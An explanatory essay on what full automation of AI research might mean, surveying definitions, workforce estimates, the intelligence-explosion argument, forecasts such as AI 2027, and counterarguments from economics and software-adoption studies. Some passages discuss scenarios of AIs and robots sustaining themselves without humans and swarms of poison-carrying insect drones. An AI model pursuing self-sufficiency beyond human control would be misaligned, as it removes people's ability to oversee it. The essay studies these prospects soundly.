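# Fully automated AI research and its effects on science, military strategy, manufacturing and cyber operations

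## What it would mean to automate AI development fully

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes collecting data, inventing algorithms and training procedures, building tools for models to use, and designing chips when the aim is better AI. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable systems, known as frontier models, and already use them to help build the next ones. AI R&D is fully automated when everyone who does this work could leave and progress would barely slow.

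In 1966 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Companies now plan for something like it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 for people from frontier companies, government and universities. The report raises the possibility that full automation of AI research would rapidly extend what AI can do in other sciences and engineering, political and military strategy, manufacturing and cyber operations. Some participants found it self-evident that a system good enough to do AI research would be good at many other things, while others expected each new field to require its own costly data collection. Much of this disagreement depends on what AI research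 involves and how much of it machines would have to do.

### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text split into tokens (short words, or pieces of longer ones) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers determine its behaviour, and nobody sets them by hand. In pretraining, a program runs the model over a vast body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model still predicts text it was not trained on. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed", because repeating a simple step at this scale produces a system that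 its makers cannot fully describe.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue a text, and developers then add reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems. The model produces many attempts at a task, a checker scores them (for example, by whether a program passes its tests or an answer is right), and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Pachocki says internal results in mid-2023 convinced OpenAI that it could train "reasoning models" this way at scale. These models write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

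All of this uses compute, meaning processors and the time they spend running. A company must divide its processors between training, experiments and running finished models (inference). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and used about 44 per cent of that capacity for inference. A single frontier training run can last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), so a company cannot try every idea at full scale.

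Agents are the systems that might replace the staff. An agent is a model running in software that lets it act over many steps. It can run commands, edit files, read the results and continue, sometimes for hours. It can also start other agents and give them instructions.

The US government's occupational database, O\*NET, describes the work of computer research scientists so broadly that the description could fit almost any software job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore divides the work at a frontier company into over sixty tasks, grouped in six phases. Suppose a team suspects that a model would reason better if its reinforcement learning included longer problems. In the *decide* phase, somebody judges whether the idea deserves processors that other teams also want. In the *design* phase, the team picks a small model to test the idea on, a version without the change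 for comparison, and a result that would count as success. In the *build* phase, it writes the training code and creates the set of problems, each with an automatic check.

Epoch AI's list of tasks needed to *run* the experiment includes watching training for faults, restoring runs that go wrong, keeping large clusters of processors working, and keeping finished models available to users. The team must then *analyse* whether the gain is real and whether it would hold in a far larger model. Finally, it must *communicate* the finding to the colleagues who choose what goes into the company's next main training run, and their choice starts the cycle again. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead, but jobs such as writing experiment code would have appeared in several stages.

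These phases do not take equal time. In an earlier Epoch AI study, AI researchers described forming a hypothesis as quick and implementing it as slow, though they thought both crucial. A system could therefore take over most of the working hours while humans still determined the overall pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar process at the company, in which a failure at any step can hold up the entire loop and people still set the priorities even as agents do more of the rest. Epoch AI cautions that its list may not fit future systems, which might make progress in ways very different from the present human workflow. For example, agents that share information in other ways may never need to write a summary memo.

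### How much of the work the machines must do

The companies tend to describe their targets by comparison with human jobs. OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, even ones that would take a skilled person several days. By its own measurements, it had one by September 2026. It aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which would advance deep learning and AI safety under human supervision and, as Fortune (2026) reports, could set its own research questions. Anthropic has used a lower bar. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic judged the risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low because the model could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, noted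 that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

Others define full automation as an AI system's ability to build its own successor. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives a chance of 60 per cent or more that a system could plausibly do this with no human involved by the end of 2028. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose *When AI builds itself* defines "recursive self-improvement" in much the same way. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports on a graded scale from researchers in China with five levels, the lowest of them largely human-led. Epoch AI rates each of its sixty-odd tasks from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement).

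Definitions based on a job title or on building a successor do not specify the pace of progress. A system might build its own successor but take ten years to do it. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra instead defines AI R&D as fully automated if dismissing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its technical progress by less than 25 per cent. Cotra admits that the 25 per cent figure is arbitrary, and places it on a longer scale with three named thresholds.

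Farming is at the bottom of the scale, because if nobody did any farm work, the tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100 per cent. A sector reaches *adequacy* when removing the people would cut output by less than 100 per cent, meaning that machines alone can make some progress, however slow. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a person paired with a chess program can do no better than defer to it on every move. The losses from removing the people and from removing the machines need not add up to 100 per cent, because each makes the other more productive. Modern farming, for example, would lose most of its yield without machines and all of it without people.

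Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors that seem likely to set the pace for the others, which gives six milestones.

| | AI research | AI production (chips, chip factories and their equipment, power plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AIs alone make some progress in improving AI | AIs and robots alone keep some chips and power coming |
| Parity | Research would lose more without the AIs than without the people | Production would lose more without the AIs and robots than without the people |
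| Supremacy | People only slow the research down | People only slow the production down |

Cotra thinks AIs could reach the research milestones in the left-hand column quickly. Present agents left to themselves would probably get stuck within weeks, but AIs might reach adequacy in research in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within one more. Cotra would not be shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy. This could easily happen unnoticed, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could only just manage it. The production milestones in the right-hand column require far more varied skills, from mining to electrical engineering, so Cotra thinks supremacy in production would imply supremacy at practically any physical goal whose success an outsider could verify, including military goals. Whether automated AI research soon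 transforms everything else therefore depends largely on how long AIs would take to get from the research milestones to the production ones.

A company can pass some of these tests and fail others. One hypothetical company makes 100 units of progress a year with its people and AIs together, but would make 60 without the people and 20 without the AIs. It has passed adequacy, and also parity, because losing the AIs would reduce its progress by 80 units and losing the people by only 40. If its agents choose their own questions, it may well have an automated researcher in OpenAI's sense. But it fails Cotra's test for full automation, because losing the people would reduce its progress by 40 per cent, and the test's limit is 25 per cent. A second hypothetical company has agents that complete every several-day task a person sets them and do nothing else. It has a research intern in OpenAI's sense,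 but it has not reached adequacy, because its progress would be zero without people to set the tasks.

Even the subtraction test has gaps. It doesn't specify how long to wait before measuring, so a company that removed its technical staff just after starting a three-month training run might look healthy for a whole quarter. The test also removes only technical staff, so a company could pass it easily while still depending on people to raise money, buy hardware and make the chips. No company is going to run the experiment, so any announcement that AI R&D is fully automated will rest on inference from partial evidence.

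### How large an automated workforce could be

Much of the interest in full automation comes from a simple calculation. A company cannot hire a million expert researchers, but once a model can do an expert's work, the company can run as many copies as its processors allow. Chan and colleagues estimate how many by dividing the tokens a developer can generate in a day by the tokens that one researcher's day of work requires. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10¹³ tokens a day. For the divisor they turn to a benchmark of AI R and D tasks, on which models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Hence:

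10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The result is 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million if the divisor could be ten times larger or smaller. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of researchers today.

The method comes from Epoch AI, whose own median estimate in October 2025 was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI estimated the daily token count in two ways. OpenAI's inference hardware could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, which at 100 to 600 billion operations per token makes between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. Usage data gave a consistent figure of 20 trillion, based on about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many tokens again from other software that calls the model.

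The divisor, the number of tokens needed for one person's day of work, is much less certain. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, which would imply 80 million workers. But GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person one hour. At that rate, a full day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the same hardware supports only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Using GPT-5's token counts in Chan and colleagues' calculation reduces their estimate from 20 million to between 1 and 12 million, so the central figure is probably too high. The benchmark behind it adds further doubt, since an agent that runs for eight hours has not necessarily done what a researcher does in eight hours.

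Chan and colleagues also state that their estimate depends on expert-level systems costing no more to run than today's. If an expert-level system needed a hundred times the compute for a day's work, the 20 million researchers would fall to 200,000. The estimate also gives research all of the inference capacity. If nine tenths of it went to paying customers instead, 20,000 would remain, only about twice the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI counted on the staff of all the frontier laboratories together. This shortage might not last, because the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, and better software accounts for a substantial part of the fall. The estimate therefore supports the claim that there would be very many automated researchers fairly soon after full automation, but it is weaker evidence that there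 would be that many on the first day. A thousand times as many researchers would not necessarily make progress a thousand times as fast, since they would all have to share the processors on which experiments run.

### Four ways the gains could reach other fields

Automated AI R&D could help a laboratory find a better battery material in four ways, which differ in what they require and how soon they could work.

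The laboratory could use the same skills that made the system a good AI researcher. Writing code, processing data and designing experiments are also useful in chemistry, and Anthropic expects systems capable of automated AI research to have skills that carry over to the rest of science. This route needs no further advance in AI once the system exists, but the system may lack "last-mile" data, the term Toner and colleagues use for the large amounts of real-world information specific to one task. AI companies have plenty of this data about their own operations but may have very little about batteries.

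The gain could instead come from a successor. If automated researchers find better ways to train models, later systems may have greater sample efficiency, meaning they can learn an unfamiliar subject from far fewer examples. This could make a battery model practical, for example, by reducing the measurements it needs from ten million to a few hundred. Cotra relies on this route to get from research to production, and expects the systems at the end of the process to learn new skills, including controlling robots, with orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Some delays would remain, because in many fields even the best experts must see the result of one trial before designing the next. Toner and colleagues treat this need for sequential experiments as a separate obstacle, which simulation and automated laboratories may or may not overcome.

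A company with a million automated AI researchers could also reassign a tenth of them to work on batteries. OpenAI already has one such transfer in mind, remarking that an automated AI researcher can double as a safety researcher. Its records for August 2026 give a small example of how fast processors can move between uses. New security rules cut the computing time allotted to experiments on its Astra models by 59 per cent in a week, and work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed time. Both uses were AI research, however, and whether a company would give up AI research for batteries depends on its priorities. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research with more effort but holds back because it considers self-improvement and automated safety research more urgent. The higher a company believes the returns to AI research are, the less reason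 it has to move its automated researchers to other fields.

The last route is better hardware. Pachocki expects AI to improve "the computational substrate itself", and AI already helps to design chips. Better chips would let the battery laboratory run larger simulations for the same money, and would do the same for every other field that depends on computing. They would also enlarge the automated workforce, since its size depends on how many tokens the processors can generate. A developer can use a better algorithm almost at once, but Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware usually requires cycles of manufacturing and construction that take years. AI might shorten those cycles through robots that automate chip-making, which would itself be a step into Cotra's right-hand column.

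## The case that every other field would soon follow

Few of the people who expect rapid change everywhere think that an automated AI researcher would also be a good chemist, general or factory manager from its first day. Most argue from a sequence in which each stage makes the next one possible. Assembled from its main versions, the argument runs:

1. AI companies automate AI research before most other skilled work, because it takes place on computers and its results are quick to check.
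2. They run millions of automated researchers, and AI improves much faster than a human staff could improve it.
3. The improved systems can pick up an unfamiliar skill from far less data than today's systems need.
4. These systems design equipment and direct human workers, and later control robots.
5. AIs and robots take over the production of chips, power and more robots, so a shortage of human labour no longer limits output.

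The same sequence could apply to fields other than batteries and missiles. A system that had completed it could learn whatever skills a field required and build whatever equipment the field lacked. This is why proponents of this view expect science, military strategy, manufacturing and cyber operations all to change within a few years.

### Why AI research is a special place to start

Automating AI research would produce AI that is better at AI research, radiology and most other things, whereas automating radiology would make radiology cheaper. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, who studies this feedback at the non-profit Forethought, thinks the top researchers behind the biggest current advances may number only in the "double digits", while a company might run millions of copies of an automated researcher. He also points out that AI companies build the models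 and produce the records of how people do AI research. They can therefore make much of the training data that an automated researcher needs.

The evidence that machines are taking over this work comes largely from automatically scored tests. Clark assembled the public results up to May 2026. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, the best score rose from about 2 per cent in late 2023 to 93.9 per cent. Anthropic also asks its models to speed up a small training program. They made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Agents did less well on a fuller research task, which was to train small models to do better on a range of benchmarks. Models trained by the best agents scored 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for versions of the same models that human researchers had trained.

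In May Clark thought that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas, but doubted that it needed to. In Clark's view, AI advances mostly through "schlep", in which researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, and repair it. An uncreative system could do the same and still improve AI, though more slowly. Clark did think that some originality was necessary, and so gave AI research without people only a 30 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, compared with 60 per cent by the end of 2028. If it had not happened by then, Clark would conclude that the present approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix.

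AI research is a poor guide to how soon other fields could be automated, because the quick checks and plentiful data that make it a good starting point are often missing elsewhere. A battery laboratory cannot check a new material by running a program, so success at automating AI research is by itself weak evidence that battery research would come next. The argument holds only if automated AI research produces systems that can work without quick checks or plentiful data.

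### What the later steps need

Davidson calls limited compute the strongest objection to a fast feedback loop. People who expect every other field to follow soon include this limit in their forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that in March 2027 has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at thirty times normal speed. Its algorithms still improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives roughly even odds that software improvements would keep accelerating one another. This would require research labour to grow faster than new ideas become harder to find.

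The case depends mostly on the claim that later systems will need far less data. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that data inefficiency will "melt away" as progress accelerates, leaving AIs that learn quickly from all sorts of experience. Part of the support for this is an estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that language models use very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood, which implies that much more efficient learning is physically possible. But this estimate is about computation rather than data. A new method might let a model learn from each battery measurement with a thousandth of the computation and still require ten million measurements. The case holds only if automated researchers find methods that need fewer examples, and if those methods work in fields where examples are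 scarce.

Under this argument, people would do the physical work until robots are good enough. In *AI 2027*, the leading AI system guides workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories to its designs. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AIs to design the first capable robots and manage the people who assemble them, so they think the change would begin gradually. This requires people to take the jobs and governments to permit the building. *AI 2027* assumes both, with very high pay drawing displaced workers into special economic zones where governments waive the usual rules.

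In the April 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra treats automating production as mainly a matter of putting AI in enough places and making enough actuators, the motors and limbs through which it would act. That requires mines, power plants and chip factories to be built nearly as fast as AIs can plan them. Cotra thinks every country would depend wholly on an automated military by the end of the process. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee disputes the whole step to automated production and thinks AI that can sustain itself without people might never arrive.

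If each of the argument's five steps had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had, the chance that all five held would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, it would be 59 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that people whose estimates for each step differ by only ten percentage points can disagree about whether the conclusion is more likely than not. The conclusion could still hold if one step failed. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion without assuming a feedback loop in AI research.

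### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin by counting research effort. They measure the contribution of AI by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to match it. As of March 2025, the cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the hardware for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. If both trends continue, AI research effort grows by

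10 × 2.5 = 25 times a year.

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research effort is growing more than 500 times faster, based on annual percentage growth (2,400 per cent against 4 per cent). Measured in doublings per year, it is growing about 80 times faster. On either measure, AI effort would far exceed human effort within a year or two of matching it.

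They find that fitting a hundred years of technological progress into ten would require research effort to rise at least 600-fold over the decade. They use a standard model of economic growth in which each advance requires more work than the last, because easy discoveries run out, and researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another. A rough check gives a similar number. Human research effort growing at 4 per cent a year would rise about 50-fold in a century, and making the same discoveries in a tenth of the time would require about ten times that effort, or a 500-fold rise.

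Their cautious case assumes that training runs stop growing just as AI reaches human level, and that no software feedback loop follows. Efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the hardware for running models doubles each year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise their estimate of the growth in effort needed for a century of progress in a decade to 10,000-fold. Growth in the cautious case is still about a thousand times greater than that, and they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

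The argument is weakest in that allowance for experiments, because the huge surplus is all in thinking. Ten million researchers cannot finish a two-year drug trial in two months. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AIs could spend the equivalent of millions of years of labour designing the most informative experiments, replace some with simulations, extract more from existing data, and direct people to run many trials at once. They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine and high-energy physics did not advance at all.

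Anyone who makes that last reply defends a large total by giving up the claim that every field follows. Clark makes a similar concession, expecting AI to raise productivity greatly wherever people use it, but slow steps such as drug trials to hold back the processes that contain them. Military risk doesn't depend on every field speeding up, because a few could be enough to produce new weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.

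### What the forecasters expect, and when

In *AI 2027*, cyber operations change first. By February 2027 OpenBrain's system is slightly worse than the best human hackers but runs in thousands of copies. China steals it, and retaliatory American cyberattacks do little damage. By December AI is far better than the best people at every intellectual task. Robot factories come in 2028 and make a million robots a month by the end of that year, less than two years after the automation of programming. By 2029 the United States and China both have swarms of insect-sized drones that carry poison, other drones to hunt them, and new missile interceptors. Scott Alexander, a co-author, finds this order hopeful in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, because governments would have to face the security problem when AI mastered hacking, before it could produce biological weapons.

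The authors chose 2027 because it was close to the single date they thought most likely. Their median estimates, the dates they considered equally likely to be too early or too late, ranged from 2028 to 2035. They have since moved these dates both later and earlier. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for automated programming was late 2029, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028.

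The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AIs than have the world's best human researchers and no AIs, which is close to Cotra's parity. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They calculate that this puts the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

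Even in the most aggressive version of their model, run less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent. They have not settled on an explanation. The surprise is a good reason to take short timelines more seriously, but it is also a reason to treat the new dates as tentative, since most of their new estimates extrapolate a trend that their model failed to predict.

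Cotra has moved in the same direction. In April 2026, Cotra's best guess was that parity in AI research was about four years away. By November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded. In a separate forecast about production, *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026) called it plausible that a population of AIs could survive and grow without humans within five to ten years.

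MacAskill and Moorhouse are less committed to particular dates. They think AI will likely match human research effort within two decades, and possibly well within one. Their conclusion would hold even if every forecast for 2027 were wrong, while *AI 2027* depends much more on a fast feedback loop in software. In conversation with Patel, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives such a loop a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent.

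### Whether a scenario counts as evidence

A critic can fairly object that a detailed story is not evidence, and that each added detail, such as a million robots a month leaving the factories in 2028, makes the story more vivid but less probable. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that much of *AI 2027* is guesswork, but reply that it rests on trend extrapolation, expert interviews and their own forecasting record, and that its dates and numbers let other people find its mistakes.

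In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. This is a good record for a forecast that many readers took for science fiction, and it gives the scenario some weight as evidence about the pace of AI development. But the predictions that had come due were about AI systems and the companies that build them, so they did not test whether a system can master a new physical science from little data, or how quickly it could get a robot factory built.

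## The case that wide use of AI matters more than AI research

Some forecasters expect AI to speed up science and industry mainly by doing very large amounts of ordinary work, because battery laboratories and AI companies alike depend on a large economy for their instruments, power and technicians. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this argument in 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were responding to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had each singled out scientific research as a main benefit of AI. Erdil and Barnett accept that AI used only to automate research would be very valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth, but they deny that research would be its most valuable use, either before or after AI overtakes people at every relevant task.

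### How much growth comes from research

Economists divide growth in output per hour of work into several sources. One is capital deepening, which means giving each worker more equipment. Another is total factor productivity, the growth left over after counting workers and equipment. It includes new technology, but also better management and practical experience. From 1988 to 2022, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year, and total factor productivity contributed about 0.8 points of that. Erdil and Barnett cite a US government estimate that privately funded research supplied 0.2 points, and they attribute a further 0.2 to public research. Research as a whole then accounts for

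(0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 1.9 ≈ 21 per cent

of the growth in labour productivity. Capital deepening accounts for about half.

Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1 per cent more labour raises US output by about 0.6 per cent, roughly five times as much as 1 per cent more research does. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They think automating all this work could eventually make the economy grow ten or more times faster than today, because a much larger economy would invest more in equipment and learn more from experience.

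The accounting probably understates research's contribution. In the textbook model of long-run growth, firms keep adding equipment because better technology keeps making it worth buying, so technology deserves some of the credit that goes to capital deepening. Dividing research's 0.4 points by labour's 0.6 roughly corrects for this and gives about 0.67 points, which is still only 35 per cent of productivity growth. Even on the much more generous assumption that research drives all growth in total factor productivity, Erdil and Barnett find that 1 per cent more research would raise output by about 0.3 per cent, half as much as 1 per cent more labour would.

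By their own figures, however, the best use of AI workers seems to depend on how many there are. If the spending ratio is also the ratio of workers, there is one researcher for every 20 other workers. If AI then supplied extra workers equal to 1 per cent of those others, they would raise output by about 0.6 per cent in ordinary jobs. In research, they would enlarge the workforce by 20 per cent and raise output by about 2 per cent, although that gain would probably take longer to arrive. Ordinary jobs would become the better use only once AI workers numbered about three quarters of the existing workforce. This calculation is crude, but it casts doubt on the claim that ordinary work is the more valuable use at every stage. Their point about incentives still holds. Most of the value of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it, so AI companies would earn more by selling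 AI for ordinary work.

### Why research might come late

Erdil and Barnett also argue that a system able to do a whole research job could already do most other jobs. They reviewed 14 tasks that the O\*NET database lists for medical scientists and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone, such as writing, coding or mathematics. Only one of the five most important tasks, standardising drug doses and procedures, was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and concluded that much of the work requires physical manipulation or long, complicated projects on a computer.

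They therefore expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it takes over research. If they are right, governments would get a warning, because several waves of job losses would come before any explosion in science or technology.

The sorting of tasks was partly guesswork. For instance, Erdil and Barnett put planning and directing studies of disease outside abstract reasoning, though a scientist can do much of the planning at a desk. A larger problem is that medicine is a poor stand-in for AI research, where most experiments are programs. A system could automate AI research without doing any physical lab work, and in that case the waves of job losses need not come first.

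They had separate reasons to doubt that automating AI research would speed up AI very much. One was that researchers also need computing hardware for experiments. Another was that software had already taken over much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. The second reason is much less convincing now, given METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic, although that estimate covers only one company.

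### From invention to use

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reach a similar conclusion by studying how technologies spread. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products, which economists call diffusion. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Later, as people adapt to the technology, software might become extremely personalised.

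Each step moves at its own speed because it depends on different people doing different work. A laboratory can improve a model as fast as it can run experiments. A hospital that wants to use the model for diagnosis needs a product that works with its records, staff who know when to overrule it, and an agreement about who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical work, adoption trails technical ability by decades because institutions and regulators change slowly. They also consider benchmark scores a poor guide to economic effects, since the scores measure progress in methods and are weak evidence of whether a product is useful. Automated AI research would speed up invention, but it would not help the hospital settle liability any faster.

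Narayanan and Kapoor kept to this position in later posts. In May 2025, they argued that no threshold of ability would lead to sudden effects, and in July they asked whether AI could even slow science. Both posts predate the acceleration at Anthropic. In the original essay, they also dismissed the usual conception of superintelligence as incoherent, so the essay offers little guidance on what would happen if AI greatly outperformed people at most work. Such a system could also shorten the later steps by building the hospital's product and training its staff, but the hospital would still have to decide for itself how far to trust the system.

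### What happened when programmers got AI agents

Software is a good place to study these delays, because programmers adopted AI early and each step from code to finished program leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer who had not, using the second developer's record from a year earlier, when private use of similar tools was less likely to distort the comparison. They measured how each pair's output diverged over the 30 weeks after adoption.

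The tools were autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that write code while a person watches, and agents that work alone and return finished changes. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Output as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
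| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged, numbered versions) | 1.3 |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent, while releases rose by 30 per cent. The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they cannot publish releases themselves.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. If output at one stage rises by a factor *A*, output at the next rises by a factor

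*G* = (0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

They chose the numbers in the formula to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Autocomplete raised lines of code 3.28-fold. For that increase, the formula gives a 1.55-fold rise in files changed, close to the 1.51-fold rise they observed. Even if *A* is infinite, *G* is only 1.59. Applied at all five later stages, the formula implies that unlimited free code would raise releases by about 9 per cent if people still did everything after the coding without help.

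Agents do help with some of those later stages. Agents supervised by a person raised releases by 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow as tools take over more of the process.

The study checked whether developers simply adopt new tools when they are about to be busy, by looking at other tools. A paid GitHub subscription with no AI features had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, an ordinary programming tool, raised them by 23 per cent. AI tools therefore seem to account for most of the increase. But the percentages are averages over individuals, including many who program only occasionally. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active, so 180 per cent is a poor estimate of the gain to a full-time professional.

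Demirer and colleagues also examined app stores. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps, taken together, received no more ratings in their first three months than before. New releases also increased in Google's app store and its browser extension store, but their downloads stayed flat or fell. They could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or people had no time to find them. Programs that people write for their own use would not appear in these figures. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts about 1.1 million public GitHub files of one type used to instruct coding agents, but cautions that rising public activity does not establish how much more usable software exists.

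The data leave out software that companies keep private, so none of this measures an AI company directly. The study still shows how human review can absorb most of a very large gain in coding, and that could happen in an AI company as long as people check the agents' work. The limit in the formula also depends on people doing the later stages. Full automation of AI research would, by definition, nearly remove that dependence, so the 30 per cent figure is of little use for predicting what would follow it.

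### Companies and armies that use their own systems

An AI company can apply a better training method to its next model as soon as the method works. Unlike an app, the method doesn't need customers to be useful. Market adoption would therefore not limit how quickly AI research improved AI, even if hospitals took decades to start using it. The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence for this reply, since it came from the company's use of AI in its own work.

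Using a system internally still leaves some delays. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. AI agents raised coding productivity there too, but output rose less. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. An AI company that wants the full benefit of its agents must either automate review or trust unreviewed work.

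An army also has no customers to persuade, and it can order its units to use a system. A new weapon can decide a war while barely affecting national output, so growth accounting is a poor guide to military effects. But an army is also the kind of large, cautious institution that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. It has to test equipment, train people to use it and choose which decisions to delegate, and it still needs factories to make whatever its AI designs. The reply is therefore strongest for work done entirely on computers, such as AI research itself and some cyber operations.

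Some people who expect rapid progress accept much of the case about ordinary work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel calls it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because present models lack basic learning abilities. But in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects automated AI research to produce systems that match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Tom Davidson likewise argues in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) that AI that excelled in the laboratory but not in the outside world could still keep improving itself.

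### Erdil's forecast in November 2026

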